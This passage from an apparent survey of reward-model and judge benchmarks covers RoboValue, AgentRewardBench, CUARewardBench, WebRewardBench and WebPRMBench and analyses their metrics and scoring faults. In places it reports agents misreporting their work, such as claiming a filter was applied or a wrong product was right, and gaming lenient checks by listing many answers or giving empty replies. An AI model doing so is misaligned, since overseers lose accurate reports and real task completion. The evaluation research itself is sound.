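| Robometer-4B | 51.4 | 56.8 | 44.5 | 19.9 |
| TOPReward-32B | 35.6 | 73.3 | 28.3 | 12.8 |

Except for RoboFAC, these models' scores fall less than half the time after the correction fails. An agent trained on such a score could learn to make corrective movements that achieve nothing.

Robometer-4B's results also show that a reversed video is a poor substitute for a real failure. Its Cycle-VOC is 89.43, but its score falls at a real error only about half the time. Liang and colleagues had trained it on videos with a reversed segment labelled with falling progress. This is close to what Cycle-VOC tests, but a real error such as dropping a pen does not look like an insertion played backwards.

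### Smooth scores and equal credit

Some of RoboValue's expected patterns are conventions that even a correct value function could violate. For example, the stability test multiplies two fractions. The first is the score's net change over a successful recording divided by the total size of its rises and falls, which is 1 if the score never reverses. The second is the share of time that the score is changing.

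The time counter gets 100 on this test, while Flora gets 24.73 and GPT-6.1 Sol 18.95. A score that rises only when the robot completes a subtask would get about 1.3 if it jumped four times in a one-minute recording sampled five times per second, because it would change in only 4 of about 300 intervals. Such a score never moves in the wrong direction and could be perfectly accurate about completed work. Liu and colleagues want frequent updates because a score that stays flat for a long time gives a learning agent no feedback on its individual movements.

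The test of equal credit uses tasks that a robot can complete in several orders. It measures how much the score rises during a subtask, such as placing a cup, and compares the rises across orders. Let G be the typical size of the rises and D their typical deviation from the median for the same subtask, both as root mean squares. The result is

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{G-D}{G+D}.$$

This metric is 1 if a subtask always earns the same rise and 0 if the deviations are as large as the rises. In the tea-set task, Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B gives cup placement much more credit when it comes last than when it comes first. Its result there is −40.98 after multiplying by 100, which means the deviations are about 2.4 times the typical rise. Over all the tasks in this test, GPT-6.1 Sol has the best result of any model, 67.41, but the time counter gets 75.45.

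Giving each subtask equal credit is also not always correct. Suppose a task has a hard subtask that succeeds 50% of the time and an easy one that succeeds 80% of the time, so the chance of completing both is 40%. The table shows how much completing each subtask raises the chance of success.

| Order | Rise from the hard subtask | Rise from the easy subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Hard one first | 0.4 | 0.2 |
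| Easy one first | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A critic that predicted these chances perfectly would score only 74. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same subtask can contribute different values, and advise reading this test together with the progress tests.

### New robots and new scenes

RoboValue repeats most of its tests with a different robot or in a different scene. The new robot has different arms and moves differently, and the new scenes change the surfaces, lighting and clutter. The goals stay the same, and the models get no extra training.

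| Scorer and test | Standard | New robot | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, success accuracy | 89.95 | 91.51 | 89.88 |
| Flora, Memory-VOC | 90.52 | 81.88 | 93.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Memory-VOC | 89.82 | 78.01 | 88.70 |
| ProcVLM-2B, success accuracy | 83.04 | 84.01 | 72.45 |
| TOPReward-32B, Cycle-VOC | 25.32 | 54.42 | 26.04 |
| Random, success accuracy | 52.34 | 41.87 | 51.29 |

The strongest models still recognise success well under new conditions, but performance on memory drops with a new robot. ProcVLM-2B, which trains on one demonstration of each task, loses more than ten points of success accuracy in new scenes. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that its judgements depend partly on what the demonstration looked like.

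A difference of several points in this test may be chance. The random scorer in the last row should get 50 in every setting, but it got 41.87 with the new robots. Each setting also uses different recordings, which may partly explain why TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC doubled with a new robot, an increase that is hard to attribute to better understanding.

### Turning ten scores into one ranking

For its public ranking, RoboValue rescales ten scores so that random output gets about 0 and a perfect result gets 100. It combines these into four group scores and then into one total, with weights of 30% each for understanding and failure recovery and 20% each for progress and consistency. The last row of the table comes from applying the same formulas to the published results for the time counter.

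| Scorer | Understanding | Progress | Failure and recovery | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 72 | 81 | 16 | 52 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 | 90 | 13 | 55 | 48 |
| Time counter | −17 | 0 | −75 | 91 | −9 |

Flora ranks first among models without a demonstration, but GPT-6.1 Sol leads it in two of the four groups. Flora is better at telling similar instructions apart, while GPT-6.1 Sol is better at detecting that a robot has undone its work. The time counter has by far the best consistency, but its total is only slightly above the −9.54 of VLAC-2B, the last-placed model.

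Missing results also affect the total. Liu and colleagues exclude the two RoboReward models from both consistency tests because their output has only five levels, and count each missing result as 0 after rescaling. This matters little for those models, whose totals are close to zero anyway. But if Flora's output were too coarse for these tests and its other scores stayed the same, its total would fall from 53 to 43 and it would lose first place. A missing result can also help a model, since VLAC-2B's measured consistency of −2.93 is worse than the 0 it would get for having no result.

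The ranking also depends on how Liu and colleagues get a progress score from each model. RoboFAC doesn't produce one, so they ask it to choose among five levels of completion and average the levels, weighted by probability. ProcVLM has a dedicated output for continuous progress, but they read the percentage from its written answer instead. Getting the scores another way could change either model's results. For four models, they varied technical settings of the tests, such as the sampling rate. The order within pairs of models stayed the same in 252 of 262 comparisons, but this check didn't vary the prompts or how they got the scores.

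### What two other robot benchmarks label

RoboRewardBench and RBM-EVAL, two other benchmarks from 2026, need less detailed labels. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give each of 2,831 real-robot recordings a single label from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's score is its mean absolute error. Most of the source videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short, and people checked every label in the test set. The benchmark can show that a model misjudged the outcome, but not when its judgement went wrong.

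Natural failures have little influence on the overall error. They come from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that supplies 1,000 of the recordings. The overall error averages over data sources instead of recordings, and the published figures imply that RoboArena has a weight of about 5%. When Lee and colleagues left the artificial failures out of training, their smaller model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797.

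The comparison between VOC and attempt rankings earlier in this section comes from RBM-EVAL. Its main test set has 976 recordings from three institutions, and none of the compared models were trained on them. Liang and colleagues label each attempt as failed, mediocre or successful, and use elapsed time as the label within successful videos. They compute VOC as an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, so a score that rises unevenly gets a lower VOC. They also check whether a video scores higher with its own instruction than with those of other tasks. RBM-EVAL can therefore detect when a model ranks a failure above a success, but it does not test whether the score falls when the error occurs.

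Liu and colleagues do not train any policies on the scores they test, so RoboValue cannot show which of these faults would do the most harm in training. Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance.

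## AgentRewardBench: expert verdicts on web agents

For web agents, as for robots, the simplest label a benchmark can give an attempt is whether it succeeded. Deciding this often takes a person, because a web task can have many acceptable outcomes and a hand-written rule may recognise only one. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena. A user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, and the agent replies in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park. The rule accepts only the park's name on its own, so the attempt counts as a failure.

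Even with repeated rollouts, something still has to decide whether each one succeeded. AgentRewardBench therefore uses expert verdicts as the reference for scoring both the official rules and language-model judges.

### What the experts labelled

The benchmark draws 351 tasks from five sources: 100 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks require looking at images) and WorkArena++ (long office tasks on a business platform), 18 simpler tasks from WorkArena, and 33 questions from AssistantBench that an agent must answer using the live web. Lù and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. They left Llama out of VisualWebArena because it cannot process images. The runs produced 1,302 trajectories, of which 1,106 form the test set.

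Six experts, all of whom do research on web agents, reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each trajectory:

- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it loop through actions that made no progress?

When a case was ambiguous, they discussed it until they could agree on a label.

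The twelve judges receive the goal, the agent's actions and usually its reasoning, plus some record of the pages. In Lù and colleagues' own design, this record is either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

### The scores in 2025

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the evaluator accepted. The table gives both as percentages for the official rules and four of the judges.

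| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav, summary of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

The published percentages imply that 295 of the 1,106 test attempts succeeded. The rules accepted 197 attempts, including 165 of the successes, and missed the other 130. The GPT-4o judge accepted 351, of which 245 were successes and 106 were failures.

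An evaluator's precision and recall determine how far its reported success rate is from the true one:

$$\frac{\text{reported successes}}{\text{true successes}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} .$$

This ratio is 0.559/0.838, or about two thirds, for the rules. It is 1.19 for the GPT-4o judge, so the judge overcounts successes by 19%. These ratios are averages and vary a lot between agents. The next table shows success rates on WebArena, in percent.

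| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rule-based success count was 89% of the experts' count for Qwen but only 56% for Claude, so dividing every agent's official score by two thirds would not correct the undercount. Both the rules and the judge rank Qwen above GPT-4o, whereas the experts rank GPT-4o higher, by only seven tasks out of 78.

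No judge had the highest precision on every benchmark. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree led on WebArena (70.2%), Claude with screenshots on VisualWebArena (64.8%), and an older design called AER-C on WorkArena (100%). Only eight attempts in the AssistantBench test set succeeded, which is too few to rank the judges.

Every judge that answered the question about side effects did very poorly on it. The highest precision was 14.1%, from a Claude judge that found 44% of the cases. The GPT-4o judge found 92% of them, but it flagged more than three quarters of all test attempts, so its precision was 7.7%. Flagging every attempt would have been almost as precise, since experts saw side effects in 72 of them, or 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge detected repetition well, with 80% precision and 97% recall, probably because a loop is visible in the list of actions, whereas to recognise a side effect, a judge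 has to identify which actions were unnecessary and what they changed.

### When precision matters and when recall does

Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main score because developers often use judges to select training data. In rejection fine-tuning, an agent makes many attempts and trains on those that the judge accepts. If the judge's precision is 70%, the agent trains on three failures for every seven successes. Low recall does less harm here because the developer can usually collect more attempts.

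Selection with such a judge is still much better than none, since only 27% of the unfiltered attempts succeeded. But precision depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge. Let r be the judge's recall, f its false-positive rate (the share of failures it accepts) and p the agent's success rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)} .$$

For the GPT-4o judge, r is 0.83 and f is 0.13. If both stayed the same on easier and harder tasks, its precision would be:

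| Agent's success rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 27% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% |

On tasks the agent rarely solves, most of the selected attempts would be failures. These are often the tasks for which a developer most wants training data.

Recall matters more than precision when successes are scarce and a person checks everything the judge accepts, because the person can discard false successes but never sees the real ones the judge rejected. Recall also matters more when monitoring for harmful actions, where missing an unwanted purchase may be worse than reviewing a harmless attempt. Someone who only wants to estimate a success rate needs precision and recall to be equal, because false successes and missed successes then cancel out.

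In reinforcement learning, rejections also change the policy. An agent that gets no reward for the full sentence about Acadia may learn to avoid full sentences or the search that found the answer. The negative predictive value, the share of rejected attempts that really failed, is 86% for the official rules and 93% for the GPT-4o judge. The rules are therefore worse at identifying failures, although they are better at selecting successes.

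### CUARewardBench and the option of no verdict

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, applies the same approach to agents that operate desktop software. It has human labels for 272 attempts by seven agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as spreadsheets and image editors. The best single judge, the open-weight model GLM-4.5V, had 82.9% precision and 77.0% recall.

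That precision is higher than 69.8%, but a larger share of attempts succeeded in CUARewardBench (51%) than in AgentRewardBench. With the same recall and false-positive rate, GLM-4.5V would have a precision of about 63% at AgentRewardBench's success rate. The tasks also differ, so the two figures are weak evidence of which judge is better.

The team also combined three judges, made from two models and two prompts, into an ensemble that gave a verdict only when all three agreed. Of the 88 attempts it accepted, 79 were successes (89.8%), and of the 90 it rejected, 84 were failures (93.3%). It gave no verdict on the remaining 94, about a third of the set. A developer can collect more attempts to replace those, but the replacements may not be equivalent. Judges probably disagree most about near misses and unusual solutions, and an agent trained without those attempts would learn nothing from them.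 The team acknowledges that it has not tested the ensemble in training.

CUARewardBench also labels 346 single steps. A step counts as correct if it raised the chance that the attempt would succeed, which is the sign of a change in state value. Here the label is an annotator's opinion, not the result of rollouts. The annotators chose steps with large effects and mostly left out redundant ones, which are hard to identify reliably. Even so, the best single judge was right only 67.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. (WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench, the subject of the next section, test whether a model can choose the better next step on a web page.)

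Judges cannot evaluate some tasks from screenshots alone. In one task, an agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size. A judge that could open the folder could easily check it. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares judges that only read a record with judges that can also use tools and inspect the environment. The judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on average in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

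### Experts as a ceiling

A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. Li (2026) reports in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that this figure comes from 84 test trajectories, so the experts disagreed on nine. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78. With so few trajectories, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 81% to 94%.

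Two experts agree with each other less often than a perfect judge would agree with either one, because both experts can be wrong. If each errs independently at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to the disagreement rate of 0.107 gives an e of 5.7%, so a perfect judge would match a single expert's labels about 94% of the time. A judge that scored much higher would be reproducing that expert's mistakes. This estimate is rough because an ambiguous instruction could mislead both experts in the same way, which would make the true error rate higher. On the other hand, discussing difficult cases should have made the final labels more accurate.

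The 2025 judges had not reached this ceiling. The GPT-4o judge's verdicts on WebArena matched the experts' 81% of the time.

Agreement is lower on harder cases. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that official checks had scored as failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench. Two newer judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, reviewed all 150. Two groups of people then reviewed 104, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. The human groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of these verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59, and with the models on 76% to 82%. These figures understate how well the newer judges would do on ordinary cases, but they show that neither people nor models judge difficult cases reliably.

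### Newer judges and better agents

Li mainly asks whether a judge makes the same errors on every agent. In AgentRewardBench, judges apparently do not. All 15 released evaluators, including the official rules, accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, 6.7 points less often. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, so Li tested the idea on 35 coding agents with judges from 2026.

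The coding agents tried to fix 250 real software issues, and the projects' own tests determined whether each fix worked. The judges saw the issue and the proposed change but could not run anything. The table gives each judge's median error rates across the agents.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

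These false-positive rates are far higher than the GPT-4o judge's 13% on web tasks, even though the judges are newer. The rates are not directly comparable, because a failed code change often looks plausible until someone runs it, while many failed web attempts end on the wrong page. The tests are also sometimes wrong. Still, the results suggest that a newer model is not necessarily a reliable judge.

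The judges were more likely to accept a failed attempt from a stronger coding agent than from a weaker one on the same issues. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82 over the three judges, and 0.94 in a later check on eight configurations of another coding system. The failures of better agents may be more convincing. A judge that is accurate enough at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the agent improves.

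It also undermines an obvious repair. If a developer knows a judge's recall r and false-positive rate f, the true success rate can be recovered from the share q of attempts that the judge accepts:

$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its new version 35% of the time. The judge's recall is 0.83 for both, but it accepts 13% of the old version's failures and 18% of the new version's. It reports success rates of 34.0% and 40.8%, a gain of 6.8 points instead of the true 5. If the developer corrects the new rate with the old version's f (13%), the result is 39.6%, and the apparent gain grows to 9.6 points. This happens because the correction removes the overestimate common to both versions but magnifies the error caused by the new version's higher f.

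In Li's data, correcting with another agent's error rates raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points on AgentRewardBench, and from 3.8 to 19.5 points for successive versions of coding agents. Li instead recommends checking a sample of both versions' current outputs with a trusted method.

Choosing among several attempts at one task is easier, since the judge only has to rank them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares attempts in pairs, using three criteria, a 20-level scale and eight repeated evaluations. The selected attempts succeeded more often than a single attempt on all four benchmarks tested, which covered coding, robotics and medical tasks.

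### Does the judge believe the agent?

In several of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe, the judge believed the agent's own account. In one, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim.

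An experiment with the GPT-4o mini judge suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. The judge's precision was 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot and 60.7% when it saw neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree, which left it little beyond the agent's actions and reasoning. Precision was slightly lower with both the screenshot and the tree than with the screenshot alone.

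Multimodal judges tend to approve what they are shown, which *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) calls "agreement bias". The paper's remedy is to have the judge first describe what a successful attempt would look like, then evaluate the agent's attempt against that description.

The agent's final message may not be the main cause, though. Using 21 agents and 100 issues, Li randomly varied whether three judges of code changes saw the agent's closing report, and detected no increase in false acceptance for any judge when they saw it. But a closing report on a code change differs from step-by-step reasoning about a web page, and these judges could read the whole change themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hiding the agent's reasoning would improve web judges.

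Screenshots seem to help newer judges find successes that the official verdict wrongly rejected. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude.

### Faults in the official rules

Researchers have been repairing WebArena's scoring rules since at least 2024. *AgentOccam* (2024) lists tasks whose reference answers contain typos, which a good agent would correct and therefore fail the exact match. It also identifies tasks in which the agent must draft a message through a shop's contact form but isn't told whether to send it.

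Two later reviews indicate how common such faults are. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined the 229 of 684 tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed. About 134 were faulty, 75 because of errors in the task or its reference answer and 59 because of the scoring. These faulty tasks make up about a fifth of the 684, but the review did not check tasks that at least one agent had passed. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports correcting 71 tasks with wrong labels.

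Dong and colleagues found that WebArena had wrongly rejected 5 of the 23 attempts they checked, or 22%. AgentRewardBench's figures imply a similar rate, 24%, across all the WebArena attempts that the rules rejected. The samples overlap, but the reviewers were different, so the agreement is useful confirmation. WorkArena, which checks specific database records, had no wrong rejections among 24. AssistantBench had none either, but 5 of its 23 tasks were impossible to complete because of dead search engines or tests meant to block bots. An annotator can easily record such a task as the agent's failure. The annotation form in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore also has annotators record whether the task was achievable.

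Faulty rules can distort comparisons as well as scores. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failures of a GPT-5.5 agent on a 165-task version of WebArena. The agent had a written memory of its progress in all four settings, and in two of them it also had written directions for similar tasks.

| Setting | Successes by the rules | After human review |
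|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and directions, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and directions, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

When the agent had no directions, raising its step limit from 15 to 25 reduced its successes by six in the official scores, but by one after review. Directions appeared to add no successes at 15 steps and eight at 25 in the official scores. After review, the gains were three and six, and neither was statistically significant.

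A review that examines only failures can raise a score but not lower it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also looked for rules that were too lenient. They applied a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, mainly checking whether passing the check means that the agent completed the task and whether completing the task requires the intended skill. Seven benchmarks had flaws on the first point and seven on the second.

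WebArena often checks only whether a reply contains the right words, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers. For tasks with no answer, its language-model grader accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, by contrast, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score in that part by 28 percentage points.

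AgentRewardBench's experts labelled both the attempts that the official rules accepted and those that the rules rejected, so the two kinds of error can be compared. The rules wrongly rejected 130 attempts and wrongly accepted 32. These errors partly cancel out in a reported success rate, but both would remain in the training signal if an agent learned from the rules.

*WebArena Verified* revises WebArena to reduce both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. It audits all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces word matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or an amount. For tasks that change a site, it checks the site's stored data. Agents must also return answers in a fixed format with a status code, which distinguishes an empty reply from a statement that no answer exists. These changes reduced wrong rejections by about 11% for the one baseline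 agent tested.

The software can also score recorded attempts without running the websites, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation. Researchers who correct a scoring rule can therefore recalculate old results instead of repeating the experiments, as long as they kept the agents' answers and a log of the network traffic.

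## WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench: choosing the better next step

A score given after an attempt is finished can come too late to help a web agent. A language model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the best one, but an agent can't buy eight non-refundable plane tickets and keep only the best. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to argue that web agents need process reward models, which can score an action before the agent takes it. Their benchmark, WebRewardBench, and the later WebPRMBench test whether such a model can identify the right next action.

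### One page and five possible clicks

Each test item consists of a goal, a web page, the agent's earlier actions and five candidate next actions, only one of which counts as right. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the 2026 submission page on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The right action is to click "Call for Papers", and a wrong one is to click "About". The table adds three more wrong clicks and invented reward model scores.

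| Click | Score |
|---|---|
| Dates | 0.70 |
| Call for Papers (right) | 0.60 |
| About | 0.40 |
| Organization | 0.20 |
| Home | 0.10 |

Pairwise accuracy compares the right action with each wrong one separately. Here the right action wins three comparisons out of four, for a score of 75%. Best-of-N accuracy gives credit only if the right action beats all the others, so this page scores 0. For M pages with Q wrong actions each, and r for the model's score,

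$$\text{pairwise}=\frac{1}{MQ}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf 1\left[r(a_i^+)>r(a_{i,q}^-)\right],\qquad \text{best-of-}N=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf 1\left[r(a_i^+)>r(a_{i,q}^-)\right].$$

An agent that follows these scores would click "Dates", so best-of-N accuracy is closer to how agents use a reward model.

Random scores would give 50% pairwise accuracy and 20% best-of-N accuracy. But some models only compare two actions at a time, so the right action has to win four comparisons in a row. For these models, random choices would give a best-of-N accuracy of only 6.25%.

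Models with similar pairwise accuracy can also have very different best-of-N accuracy. A model with 80% pairwise accuracy makes 0.8 mistakes per page on average. Its best-of-N accuracy is 20% if it makes one mistake on each of 80% of the pages, but 80% if it makes all four possible mistakes on 20% of the pages and none elsewhere. On WebPRMBench, GPT-4o-mini has slightly higher pairwise accuracy than GPT-5 (82.6% against 82.1%) but much lower best-of-N accuracy (56.9% against 65.5%).

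### WebRewardBench and its checklists

WebRewardBench has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on public websites, and 69 from WebArena tasks that the researchers demonstrated themselves. The right action is the one the demonstrator took. GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL generated alternatives. The researchers removed alternatives that might also work, first with rules and then manually, which left four wrong actions per step.

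Web-Shepherd, the reward model that Kim and colleagues trained, starts by writing a checklist of sub-goals for the task. For each candidate action, it then writes feedback and answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each item. With L items, the score is

$$r=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right].$$

Suppose a checklist has three items, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for "Yes" and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 for "In Progress". "In Progress" counts half, so the items contribute 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and the score is their mean, 0.5. Web-Shepherd averages this score over five sampled responses. Scoring from a single written answer instead lowered the larger model's accuracy from 86.1% to 67.4%, probably in part because having only a few possible answers produces many ties.

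The table gives the percentage of steps on which each judge scored the right action highest, averaged over four test sets. With five candidates, this is the same as best-of-N accuracy.

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.6 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | – | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | – | 81.9 | 86.1 |

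Kim and colleagues report a gain of about 30 points over GPT-4o, which matches the smaller model's lead when both judges receive the reference checklist. The lead grows to 43 points when each judge writes its own checklist. The paper also reports 85% for Web-Shepherd and 5% for GPT-4o-mini on WebArena, but these are the shares of tasks on which the judge got every step right. There are only 20 tasks, so Web-Shepherd got 17 fully right and GPT-4o-mini got one without a checklist, or three with one.

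Some of Web-Shepherd's advantage may come from how the researchers built the data. Each action comes with a written reason. The demonstrators left none, so a language model wrote reasons afterwards for the actions already chosen as right. In the training data, that model also saw the page each action led to. A reward model trained on these examples could learn to recognise explanations written with hindsight. It could also learn patterns typical of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL, which supplied rejected actions for both the training data and the benchmark. Repeating the test without any reasons would show how much these cues contribute.

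### WebPRMBench

WebPRMBench has 1,150 states, each with one right and four rejected actions, which makes 4,600 pairs. Its 707 Mind2Web states are probably the same as those in WebRewardBench, since the numbers match. The other 443 come from AgentRewardBench, where experts judged whole attempts. Annotators selected the shortest successful attempts and removed any remaining detours. A wider group of models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, proposed candidates for the rejected actions, and rules and human reviewers again removed any that might work.

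Zhang and colleagues' own reward model, WebArbiter, compares two actions at a time. It writes criteria for each case, such as progress towards the goal, and picks the action that better meets them. It was trained first on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for agreeing with the label and −1 for disagreeing. The table gives best-of-N accuracy in percent.

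| Model | Mind2Web (707 states) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| WebArbiter, 8 billion | 94.1 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 76.66 |

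The strongest model's average of 76.66% gives each environment equal weight, so one AssistantBench state counts as much as 24 Mind2Web states. WebArbiter's training pairs all come from Mind2Web websites. Across all states from the other three environments, its 8-billion-parameter version picks the better step about 67% of the time and GPT-5 about 68%. WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 therefore comes almost entirely from Mind2Web and five more correct choices on AssistantBench.

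Web-Shepherd's results on the two benchmarks are hard to reconcile. The larger model ranks the right action first on at least 94% of WebArena steps in WebRewardBench but only 44% in WebPRMBench. Even with only 69 such steps in WebRewardBench, the gap is too large to be due to chance. WebPRMBench's new sources of right and wrong actions may be harder, or the model may have relied on cues that the new data lacks. The teams may also have run the model differently, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap, because on the Mind2Web states that the benchmarks seem to share, the model scores 74% in WebPRMBench and 77% in WebRewardBench with its own checklists.

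A reward model given only the current page must score each candidate action without information about its outcome. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) adds a written prediction of the next page for each candidate. With the same base model and preference data, this raised average best-of-N accuracy from 55.8% to 72.7%. Predictions from an existing model trained to reproduce the whole next page already gave 67.6%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the paper's own predictor. That predictor, trained to describe how one action's outcome differs from another's, added the remaining five points.

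### Did better scores help the agents?

Both teams tested their reward models on WebArena-Lite, the 165-task version of WebArena. At each step, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o proposed five actions and a reward model chose one. Kim and colleagues sampled 20 responses per step and kept the five most frequent actions. Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament to choose among the five actions, so the right action needs at most three wins to be chosen. The table gives success rates in percent.

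| Source of results | Action chosen by | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The agent, without search | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 24.5 | 33.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WebArbiter, 7 billion | 40.5 | 47.0 |

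The best evidence comes from changing the judge within one team's set-up, which produced gains too large to be mostly luck. With the GPT-4o agent, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Web-Shepherd raised successes from 44 to 65 out of 165. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, WebArbiter raised them from 50 to 72 out of 155.

WebArbiter's reported lead of up to 6.4 points over Web-Shepherd is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues took Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it. The published percentages also imply that WebArbiter's runs covered ten fewer tasks. With the GPT-4o agent, they correspond to 72 successes in 155 tasks for WebArbiter and 65 in 165 for Web-Shepherd, and the standard error of the difference is between five and six points.

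The software around the agent can matter more than that. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports 13.9% for GPT-4o without search on WebArena-Lite, less than half of Kim and colleagues' 31.5%. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) reports that its reward model lowered GPT-4o's success on GitLab tasks from 56.25% to 41.18%, and suggests that code-hosting sites differ too much from the reward model's training data. The 56.25% exactly matches Kim and colleagues' baseline, but 41.18% is not a possible result on their 32 GitLab tasks, so the drop may partly reflect a different set-up.

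WebPRMBench scores don't always predict which judge will help an agent more. GPT-4o-mini scores well above Web-Shepherd, even on WebArena pages, yet both agents did much better with Web-Shepherd as the judge. Exactly one of the benchmark's five candidates is right, but in a live search several may be good, so the choice hardly matters, or all may be bad, so no judge can help.

The runs with predicted pages, which all used the same software, provide more encouraging evidence. GPT-4o solved 23 of 165 tasks without search, 36 when it chose among five of its own proposals, and 47 when it also saw the predicted page for each. The same kind of information had improved best-of-N accuracy on WebPRMBench.

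### When the right action is the demonstrated one

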